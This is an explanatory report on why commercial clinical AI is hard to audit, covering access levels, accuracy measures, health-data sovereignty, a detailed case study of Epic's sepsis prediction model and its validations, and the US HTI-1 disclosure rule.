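# Why commercial AI platforms are hard to audit in clinical settings: explainability, transparency and data sovereignty

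## What an audit of clinical AI needs, and what a vendor can withhold

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that learns patterns from past medical records, scans or text and applies them to new patients. Hospitals use it to predict which patients will deteriorate, read images and draft consultation notes. They commonly buy it from a vendor, a company that sells or hosts the product, so the people responsible for its effect on patients often do not know how it works. In an audit, someone other than the product's builder checks what the system does, how well it does it and what happens to the data it uses.

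Clinical AI needs auditing because a model learns any patterns in its training data that help it predict, and some of them have nothing to do with disease. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker et al., 2022) gives the example of a skin cancer model that responds to the marks surgeons draw on the skin instead of to the lesion. Such a model could do well at the hospital that supplied its data and badly at one where surgeons mark skin differently. It could also fail for one group of patients while its average performance stays good.

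### Four kinds of product

How much an outsider can check depends a good deal on what the hospital bought.

Some models are part of the electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital uses to keep patient records. The EHR vendor builds the model, which computes a score from data already in the record. Epic, an American EHR company, supplies a sepsis score of this kind. The hospital has the score and a record of what later happened to the patient, but the vendor chose the variables and set their weights.

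Software that marks a suspected fracture on an X-ray is usually legally a medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such a device against a stated intended use and clears it for sale, which gives an auditor an official starting point. But the clearance describes the product only as it was when cleared. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review, points out that manufacturers can issue later model updates under a change plan that the FDA cleared in advance, and that hospitals need a process for accepting or declining them.

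Commercial no-code platforms let hospital staff build a model with little or no programming. Staff upload labelled images, and the platform chooses and trains the model, a technique called automated machine learning (AutoML). Unlike in the usual case, the hospital knows the training data because it supplied them, but it may know very little about the model.

The fourth kind is a general-purpose language model that runs on the vendor's computers. The hospital sends text over the internet and gets text back. The vendor holds the model and the training data, can replace one version with another, and receives patient information with every request.

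### What the auditor needs, and who holds it

Liu and colleagues adapt a general audit procedure to medicine. The auditor sets the scope, maps the system and the clinical task it is used for, collects documents and data, tests the system, and then decides what to change. A hospital finds out which documents and data it lacks when it tries to collect them.

| What the auditor needs | What it is for | Who usually holds it |
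|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Shows which patients and decisions the model is meant for | The vendor writes it; the hospital judges whether its own use fits |
| Training data | Show which patients the model learned little about | The vendor, or the hospital on a no-code platform |
| Exact version | Ties a test result to one particular model | The vendor; the hospital only if the vendor reports it |
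| Inputs and outputs | Allow a comparison of what went in with what came out | The hospital, if its systems save them; also the vendor, if it hosts the model |
| Patient outcomes | Show whether the output was right | The hospital |
| Logs | Record when an output appeared and whether staff overrode it | Both, in pieces |
| Path of the data | Shows which companies and countries the data pass through | The vendor and its subcontractors |

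Liu and colleagues rate access to the full training set as a low priority for auditors, because a model's errors on its training data often bear little relation to its errors in use. A deep learning model can make almost no mistakes on its training examples and still perform poorly on new ones. Liu and colleagues ask instead for a datasheet that describes in detail where the data came from, whom they cover and who labelled them. If the datasheet shows that the training data included few children, an auditor can start by testing how well the model performs on children.

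More basic audit requirements also cause problems. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* proposes that, for any examination involving AI, a department should be able to say which model and version produced the output, what data was used to train and validate it, who monitors its performance, and what happens when performance drifts. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) recommends recording the unit, measurement procedure and calibration status of each laboratory value used as an input. Two laboratories can report the same substance on different scales, and a model cannot detect the difference. *Equity at the point of care*, a 2026 paper on obstetric emergencies, calls for logs of outputs and overrides that cannot be altered, and for a new audit after every update or change of threshold.

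Outcome data are the strongest evidence a hospital can bring to an audit, but they take effort to collect. Liu and colleagues note that the correct answer for each case may not be routinely recorded in live use, so auditors have to rely on weaker evidence such as adverse event reports. They propose that vendors and users share responsibility for the audit because each holds information the other lacks.

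### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor may have to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view inside the model, for instance the probabilities behind an output. White-box access opens the whole model, including its parameters, which are the numbers learned in training. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as documentation, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) instead counts source code as part of white-box access, and adds that white-box access typically excludes the training data.

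*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the usual access for each type of auditor: white-box for a company's own teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, grey-box or white-box for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers and users. A hospital that buys a finished product normally has black-box access, and sometimes less. For example, a score built into an EHR runs on the patients the hospital admits, and staff may have no way to enter an invented patient and see how the score changes.

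Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough. Cen and Alur call it the necessary minimum, since it at least yields evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues think it falls well short because there are too many possible inputs to try, testing can miss rare failures, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the flaw. They also report that Google, lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Liu and colleagues, who are clinicians and medical AI researchers with no product to defend, come close to agreeing with Google. They find white-box access useful but rarely possible because of intellectual property, and think an auditor can get most of the same benefit by running new cases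 through the model.

An experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, partly explains how both camps can be right. They trained more than 3,000 small models and then a neural network to audit them, varying how much of each model the auditor could inspect, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another task, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or substituted the model's answer to a different query. When the auditor saw only the yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than chance, however many queries it made.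 It improved only as the researchers revealed more of the model's internals.

These were toy models with five inputs and synthetic data, so the numbers do not carry over to a hospital, though the direction of the results probably does. A hospital mainly needs cases and outcomes to learn how a product performs on its own patients, but it needs access to the model's internals if it doubts that the vendor is reporting honestly.

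### Transparency, explainability and validation

People who call a product "opaque" may be complaining about its transparency, explainability or validation. Transparency concerns what the vendor discloses. For some years a US rule required EHR vendors to disclose 31 facts, known as source attributes, about each predictive tool. Explainability concerns why the model gave a particular output for a particular patient. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. For a more complex model, a second method can produce a post hoc explanation, which may not match the real calculation. Validation concerns whether the output is right, and external validation measures performance on patients from a place or period that the builder did not use.

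A vendor could publish its whole formula and the formula could still be wrong for a given ward. A model can also pass validation even if nobody can explain it, as with many image readers. Of disclosure, explanation and validation, validation bears most directly on the patient, but it isn't enough. Liu and colleagues count a correct output that rests on flawed reasoning as an error, because it is a sign of failures to come. Disclosure also has limits, because published information needs expert interpretation and outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes these points about the companies that build the most capable general models, but they also apply to clinical AI.

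### Measuring whether a model is right

Suppose, to invent an example, that a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

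PPV depends on how common the condition is. If the same model is used on a ward where only 20 in 1,000 patients have it, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition and 98 of the 980 who don't. PPV drops to 14%, so about six in seven alerts are false.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alert. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The invented hospital has 100 patients with the condition and 900 without it, which makes 90,000 pairs. If the sick patient has the higher score in 81,000 of them, AUROC is 0.90. That figure looks good in a brochure, but it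 doesn't show how many false alarms a ward will get.

*A Clinical-Operational Framework for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use in Infection Risk Management* (2026) adds stability over time, results for subgroups, and calibration (for example, whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk fall ill). A hospital has the patient outcomes that these measures need, so it can calculate them without the vendor's help if it can save the model's scores.

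### Where the data sit, and whose courts can reach them

Data residency is the physical location of stored data, while data sovereignty concerns whose laws and authorities can compel access to the data, wherever they are. In *Health data sovereignty*, Timmermann, Atenas and colleagues (2026) caution that people also use "sovereignty" for the control that communities or individual patients might claim over their data, but hosting contracts mostly concern the legal sense.

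Canada illustrates the difference between data residency and data sovereignty. According to CP24's *Stored in Canada, owned in the US* (2025), three American companies, Epic, Cerner and MEDITECH, dominate the management of hospital and clinic records there, and the cloud servers, many of them on Canadian soil, typically belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a section that Congress added in 2018 through the CLOUD Act, obliges providers to disclose, under the Code's procedures, customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether those data are inside or outside the United States. Storing data in Canada therefore does not clearly secure Canadian sovereignty over them. Geist (2025), in *Ensuring the Sovereignty and Security of Canadian Health Data*, raises concerns about American surveillance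 and about the money to be made from the data, including through AI.

The law firm Osler stresses that the CLOUD Act creates no surveillance powers and gives no unfettered access to data in Canada. The Government of Canada's *Digital Sovereignty* (2025) found no documented case of a foreign government seeking Canadian enterprises' data from their suppliers. That finding is only partly reassuring. The government's 2018 white paper, *Data Sovereignty and Public Cloud*, identified the main risk as another law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer about an order, so such an order would leave no documented case.

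The white paper's remedies include encryption with keys that only the customer holds. It acknowledges that this leaves a gap, because a cloud application has to decrypt data before processing them. The gap is large for AI, since a hosted language model needs the decrypted record to summarise it.

### Open-weight and open-source

Data can stay local if the model runs locally, which is possible with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Vendors and journalists often call these models open-source, but they may not meet the definition of open-source AI set by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Besides the parameters, it also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

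The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that when volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Pythia from the group EleutherAI passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components, legal terms or both. The definition does not require developers to release raw training data, partly because some cannot lawfully share patient records. Those developers must instead describe the records in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own.

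With an open-weight model, the auditor can inspect the parameters and test a version that nobody else can change, and the hospital can run the model without sending data outside. The developer may still disclose nothing about the training data.

### Why vendors keep things back

Vendors most readily cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information, and the concern is legitimate. A company may have spent years assembling and labelling its data, and a competitor with the model's parameters could copy the product. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues list ways outsiders have used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, train a cheaper imitation or extract pieces of the training data. When the training data are patient records, extraction is also a privacy risk, so a vendor that refuses to hand over its data may be protecting the patients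 of other hospitals.

Vendors and auditors both have reason to keep their test cases secret. If a vendor publishes its cases, rivals can tune their products to them, and the test stops being a useful measure. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars behaved differently under test conditions. Auditors face the same risk if a vendor sees their test cases. Datasheets, version histories and a service for outside testing also take staff time, and a small company may have to answer the same questions from every hospital it sells to.

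Brundage and colleagues observe that companies in other industries routinely show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. Casper and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room. These measures suit parameters and training data, whose disclosure could harm the vendor. They are hardly necessary for a datasheet, which Liu and colleagues think vendors should provide whenever possible, or for a version number, which is even less likely to reveal a trade secret.

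## Epic's sepsis model: a widely used score that hospitals had to test themselves

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early sepsis can look like many less dangerous illnesses, so hospitals want software that checks every patient's record and flags likely cases. Epic released such a tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals activated it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

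### What Epic told its customers

Epic disclosed some details of the model. It is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and turns the total into a risk score. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, which makes the formula less likely to pick up chance patterns. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki that the model has 50 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and past hospital visits. Epic derived the weights from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, which it did not name. The software recalculates the score, from 0 to 100, about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

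According to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's information sheet gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. From those figures, a hospital would expect the model to rank a patient with sepsis above a patient without it about four times in five.

That expectation depended on how Epic defined sepsis. In the past records used to train the model, Epic identified cases from hospital billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Andrew Wong, who led the best-known test of the model, told MedCity News (2021) that billing codes are notoriously inaccurate records of patients' illnesses. Billing practices also differ between departments and hospitals.

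The starting time caused a subtler problem. Karandeep Singh, a physician and data scientist who worked with Wong at the University of Michigan, told Malcom that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. But clinicians miss some cases, and hospitals most need warnings about those.

### The Michigan test

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, was an Epic customer. Its researchers compared the scores the model had given 27,697 adult patients during 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019 with the patients' outcomes. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

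The researchers combined two official definitions of sepsis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses one to count cases nationally, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, uses the other to judge hospitals' care. They excluded scores recorded after a patient had met the definition, because a warning at that point comes too late to predict sepsis.

The AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's range. The researchers reported that, at an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis and flagged 6,971 hospitalisations overall. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

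| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the 6,971 hospitalisations it flagged, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model did better than chance. It flagged 18% of hospitalisations, and flagging the same number at random would have caught about 18% of sepsis cases rather than 33%.

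The figure of eight assumes that staff assess each patient only once, at the first alert. Under other alerting rules, staff would have to assess 15 or 109 patients for each case, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation.

An alert is also of little use if the doctor has already acted. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed.

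### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement to Jercich for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration, without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said they had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed, and that customers have "complete transparency" into it.

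The objection to the threshold is weak. Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6 for the hospital's real alerts, and 6 lies within the range that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases than the two-thirds already missed at 6. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold would not have changed the figure of 0.63.

The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, because delayed antibiotics can kill. But the model flagged about 38 hospitalisations for each of those patients, and a study of past records can't show whether doctors would have acted on the right alert.

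Singh accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and he thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study that supports this explanation. In it, Cull and colleagues tested the same version of the model against diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. An auditor who defines sepsis roughly as Epic did may well confirm Epic's number.

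### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

Auditors also have to decide which of the model's scores to count. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 10:15 the model's score passes the threshold, partly because its inputs include medication orders. At noon the patient's organs deteriorate enough to meet the definition of sepsis. An auditor who counts every score before noon would credit the model with a warning nearly two hours ahead, while one who stops counting at 10:00 would record a missed case.

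In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice matters by evaluating the same model three times with different cut-offs. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

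| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before both the definition and the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appears to perform better than Epic advertised when every score is included, but it does no better than chance when only the scores from before clinicians acted are counted. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

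Kamran and colleagues suspected that the model's score partly reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis, a problem called label leakage. But the record also contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model and explains some of the drop. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a basic comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Under the stricter cut-off, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop in Epic's model therefore seems to come from the difficulty of early prediction, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians do.

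The strictest cut-off may also be a little unfair to Epic. Lactate was the first of the orders in nearly half of the hospitalisations with sepsis, and a doctor who orders one blood test has not necessarily recognised sepsis. An alert an hour later could still help. When Kamran and colleagues ignored the test orders and set the cut-off at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.55, which is still close to chance.

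The length of the prediction window made a similar difference at Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) analysed 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. The model raised alerts in 7,183 of them. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, the window Epic recommends, PPV was 7.6% and sensitivity 14.7%. When sepsis at any point in the visit or hospital stay counted, PPV was 31.4% and sensitivity 41.5%. The longer window changed 1,703 of the same alerts from false alarms to correct ones.

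Many of those extra successes were too late to help the doctors. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

A 2023 study of five hospitals, which EHRIntelligence reported, compared Epic's model with two simpler scores. SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) checks temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) rates how badly each organ system is failing. At thresholds of 8 to 10, Epic's model distinguished sepsis better than either score, but it missed more cases and was slower. Clinicians had typically shown that they suspected an infection 68 to 145 minutes before Epic's score reached those thresholds.

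Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the thresholds in that study were several points higher than most of its customers used, and that lower ones would give earlier alerts. This is true, but in 2021 Epic had criticised the Michigan researchers for setting the threshold too low. A hospital using this model has to accept more false alarms to get earlier warnings.

### Why results differ between hospitals

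The model's performance also depends on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. One plausible reason is that very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and test results whether or not they have sepsis. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. A big university hospital like Michigan's is therefore a hard place to test one, though it is also the kind of hospital with the staff to do so.

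This may help explain the strongest evidence in favour of Epic's first model, a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Some patients received standard care, and for others the record also displayed the sepsis warning. Barey told Siwicki that patients with sepsis in the warning group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer. MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned on the warning for everyone.

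A randomised trial is better evidence of benefit to patients than any AUROC, but this one tested more than the model, because doctors and pharmacists worked together on the alerts. Barey credited the combination of people, process and technology. MetroHealth had checked the model on its own patients before the trial. In a later evaluation in MetroHealth's emergency department, cited by Dutta and colleagues, the first version had an AUROC of 0.77, well above the 0.63 found at Michigan.

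A different vendor's sepsis model for children also performed worse than the vendor had reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) independently tested it at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. Even so, after the hospitals introduced the model's alert, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change on the edge of statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of children with sepsis, which could have been chance.

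The researchers compared one period with another, so they couldn't rule out that care was improving for other reasons. The alert also prompted staff to gather and discuss the child, which may have helped regardless of how good the score was.

One hospital's results might not be typical of Epic's customers, so researchers at Northwell Health, a large New York health system, pooled the published studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, close to what the Michigan researchers had found. Epic's tool for predicting deterioration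 on the ward did best, at 0.79, and its tool for predicting missed appointments did worst, at 0.62. Three tools, including the sepsis model, averaged below the range Epic had published.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the studies varied widely in design and population, so the average of 0.65 is a poor predictor of results at any one hospital. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model allows for differences between hospitals.

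### The second version

Epic started work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Version 2 addresses several of the criticisms. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a consensus definition commonly used by researchers that requires both signs of infection and worsening organ function. Each hospital can also train the model on its own past patients.

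Epic also replaced the weighted formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The new model is more accurate but harder to explain. With some patience, a person can follow a weighted sum of 50 variables, but hardly a long series of trees.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth. The original, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than version 2 at every site. Version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. This time, the results agreed with Epic's own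 figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and PPV was between 13% and 26%. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

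Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, before any clinician saw its scores. They trained it on about 250,000 of the health system's own patient encounters, let it run from March to August 2024, and then evaluated its predictions on 198,494 new encounters against three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
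|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research, and the label for training version 2 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | The CDC's national surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and scores were the same in each row, but more than twice as many patients had sepsis under one definition as under another. The model had its highest AUROC under SEP-1, but a larger share of its alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients counted as having sepsis under that definition. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases, with a PPV of 11% and a median warning of 3.4 hours.

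The overall AUROC of 0.89 also needs careful interpretation, because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of those patients had sepsis, and someone with a sprained ankle is easy to tell apart from a possible sepsis case. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The 2021 Michigan study included only hospitalisations, so part of the apparent improvement from 0.63 to 0.89 comes from the choice of patients. The comparison by Wong and colleagues is more reliable because both versions scored the same people.

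Dutta and colleagues report that version 2, unlike the original, did not perform significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before treatment. This summary is a little generous, because for Sepsis-3 the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they stopped counting predictions at the first lactate order, although it did not fall when they stopped at blood cultures or antibiotics.

A team at Tufts found an even larger gap by evaluating each prediction separately. Most studies use each patient's highest score of the stay and check whether that patient developed sepsis, but nurses and doctors see the scores one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%. The per-patient figures are relevant to a hospital that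 puts patients on a watch list for their whole stay, but the per-prediction figures are more relevant if it sends alerts to nurses' phones.

### A model from a hospital

After the Michigan study, Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for more open-source models that hospitals can easily test and turn off if they don't work. Some hospitals have built their own models. Duke Health in North Carolina trained a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, on its own patients' records and began using it in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital.

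In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency department encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC varied little across the four sites, from 0.906 to 0.960, so the model seems to have still performed well after moving from a university hospital to a community one.

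This does not show that hospitals build better models than vendors do. Sepsis models score well in populations like Summa's emergency patients, and version 2 of Epic's model reached 0.90 and 0.92 at Emory and MetroHealth, where most patients also had short emergency visits. The Summa study was an external validation, because the patients came from elsewhere, but it was not fully an outside audit, because members of the Duke team that built Sepsis Watch took part. The Michigan researchers had no stake in Epic's model. Sepsis Watch's advantage is that its builders published a test at another health system, with results for each site.

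### What the auditors had, and why they came late

All the teams that tested Epic's model needed the stored scores, patients' outcomes and times of clinicians' orders from their hospitals. None needed the model's weights to show how often it was right. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that an auditor can learn most of what matters by running cases through a model.

Finding out why the score failed was harder. Kamran and colleagues suspected that its antibiotic inputs were part of the reason, but had to infer this from the timing of orders and from their comparison model. If they had been able to edit Epic's formula, they could have removed those inputs, rescored the same patients and measured the difference.

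Epic's "complete transparency" also extended only to its customers. Dutta and colleagues note that customers can get the full details of how Epic developed version 2, citing a document on Epic's customer website. Wong and colleagues, all at hospitals that use Epic, cite a February 2025 Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's accuracy figures. A patient, a journalist or a hospital still choosing between vendors would have had trouble getting either.

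Testing the model took skilled work. Analysts and engineers at Michigan checked by hand that their software was picking up treatment orders correctly. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 patient records to confirm that their database queries identified sepsis correctly. Many smaller hospitals lack the staff to do this, and Wong and colleagues say health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

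Hospitals also had little chance to test the model before adopting it. Only those with Epic's software could produce the scores, and they then had to wait months for enough sepsis cases. The US rule requiring vendors to disclose facts about such tools did not yet exist when Epic launched the first version.

A hospital can avoid some of the risk by first running the model silently, without showing clinicians its alerts, as Mass General Brigham did. This also keeps the alerts from affecting the result. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 after it went live and acknowledge this problem, though sepsis rates at their sites did not rise after the switch. They had wanted to run both versions silently, but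 the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

Version 2 was also widely used before the first independent study of it across several health systems came out in February 2026. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, four years after the Michigan study.

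## The US rule on AI disclosure in health records, and its repeal in 2026

No US rule required Epic to describe its first sepsis score when hospitals began using it in 2018. In December 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), finalised a rule that would require such disclosure, titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-1). From January 2025, EHR vendors had to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied, and had to manage the tool's risks. In October 2026, ONC finalised another rule with the same title, HTI-5, which ends both duties on 28 December 2026.

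### Which tools HTI-1 covered

ONC influences vendors through its certification programme for EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so a vendor without it would struggle to sell to them. More than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz.

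ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), known as HTI-1, defines a tool as predictive if it learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction or a recommendation. The model's complexity doesn't matter, so Epic's original sepsis score, a weighted sum, counts as much as a neural network does. An alert that fires whenever a doctor prescribes two drugs known to interact does not count, because experts wrote its rule. HTI-1 required much less information about such alerts.

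The duty fell on the EHR vendor even if another company had built the model. ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide for vendors, explains that the duty applied to any predictive tool supplied as part of the certified product. If a hospital bought a tool separately and connected it to its records, as happens with many tools that read medical images, the EHR vendor did not have to describe it.

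### The 31 attributes

ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) describes the nine groups of attributes in detail. DSI stands for decision support intervention, ONC's term for software that helps a clinician make a decision.

| Group | Number | What the vendor had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for its development, what value it produces and what type of output that is |
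| Purpose | 4 | The intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinician's decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Which patients the training data included and excluded, whether the tool uses facts such as race, sex or age as inputs, how well the data represent different groups, and how relevant they are to the place of use |
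| Fairness process | 2 | What the developer did to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the tool was tested on outside data, who tested it, which groups the data represented and how the test worked |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the training source, the same on outside data, and studies of the tool's effect on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How and how often someone checks validity and fairness over time, and the results on local data |
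| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

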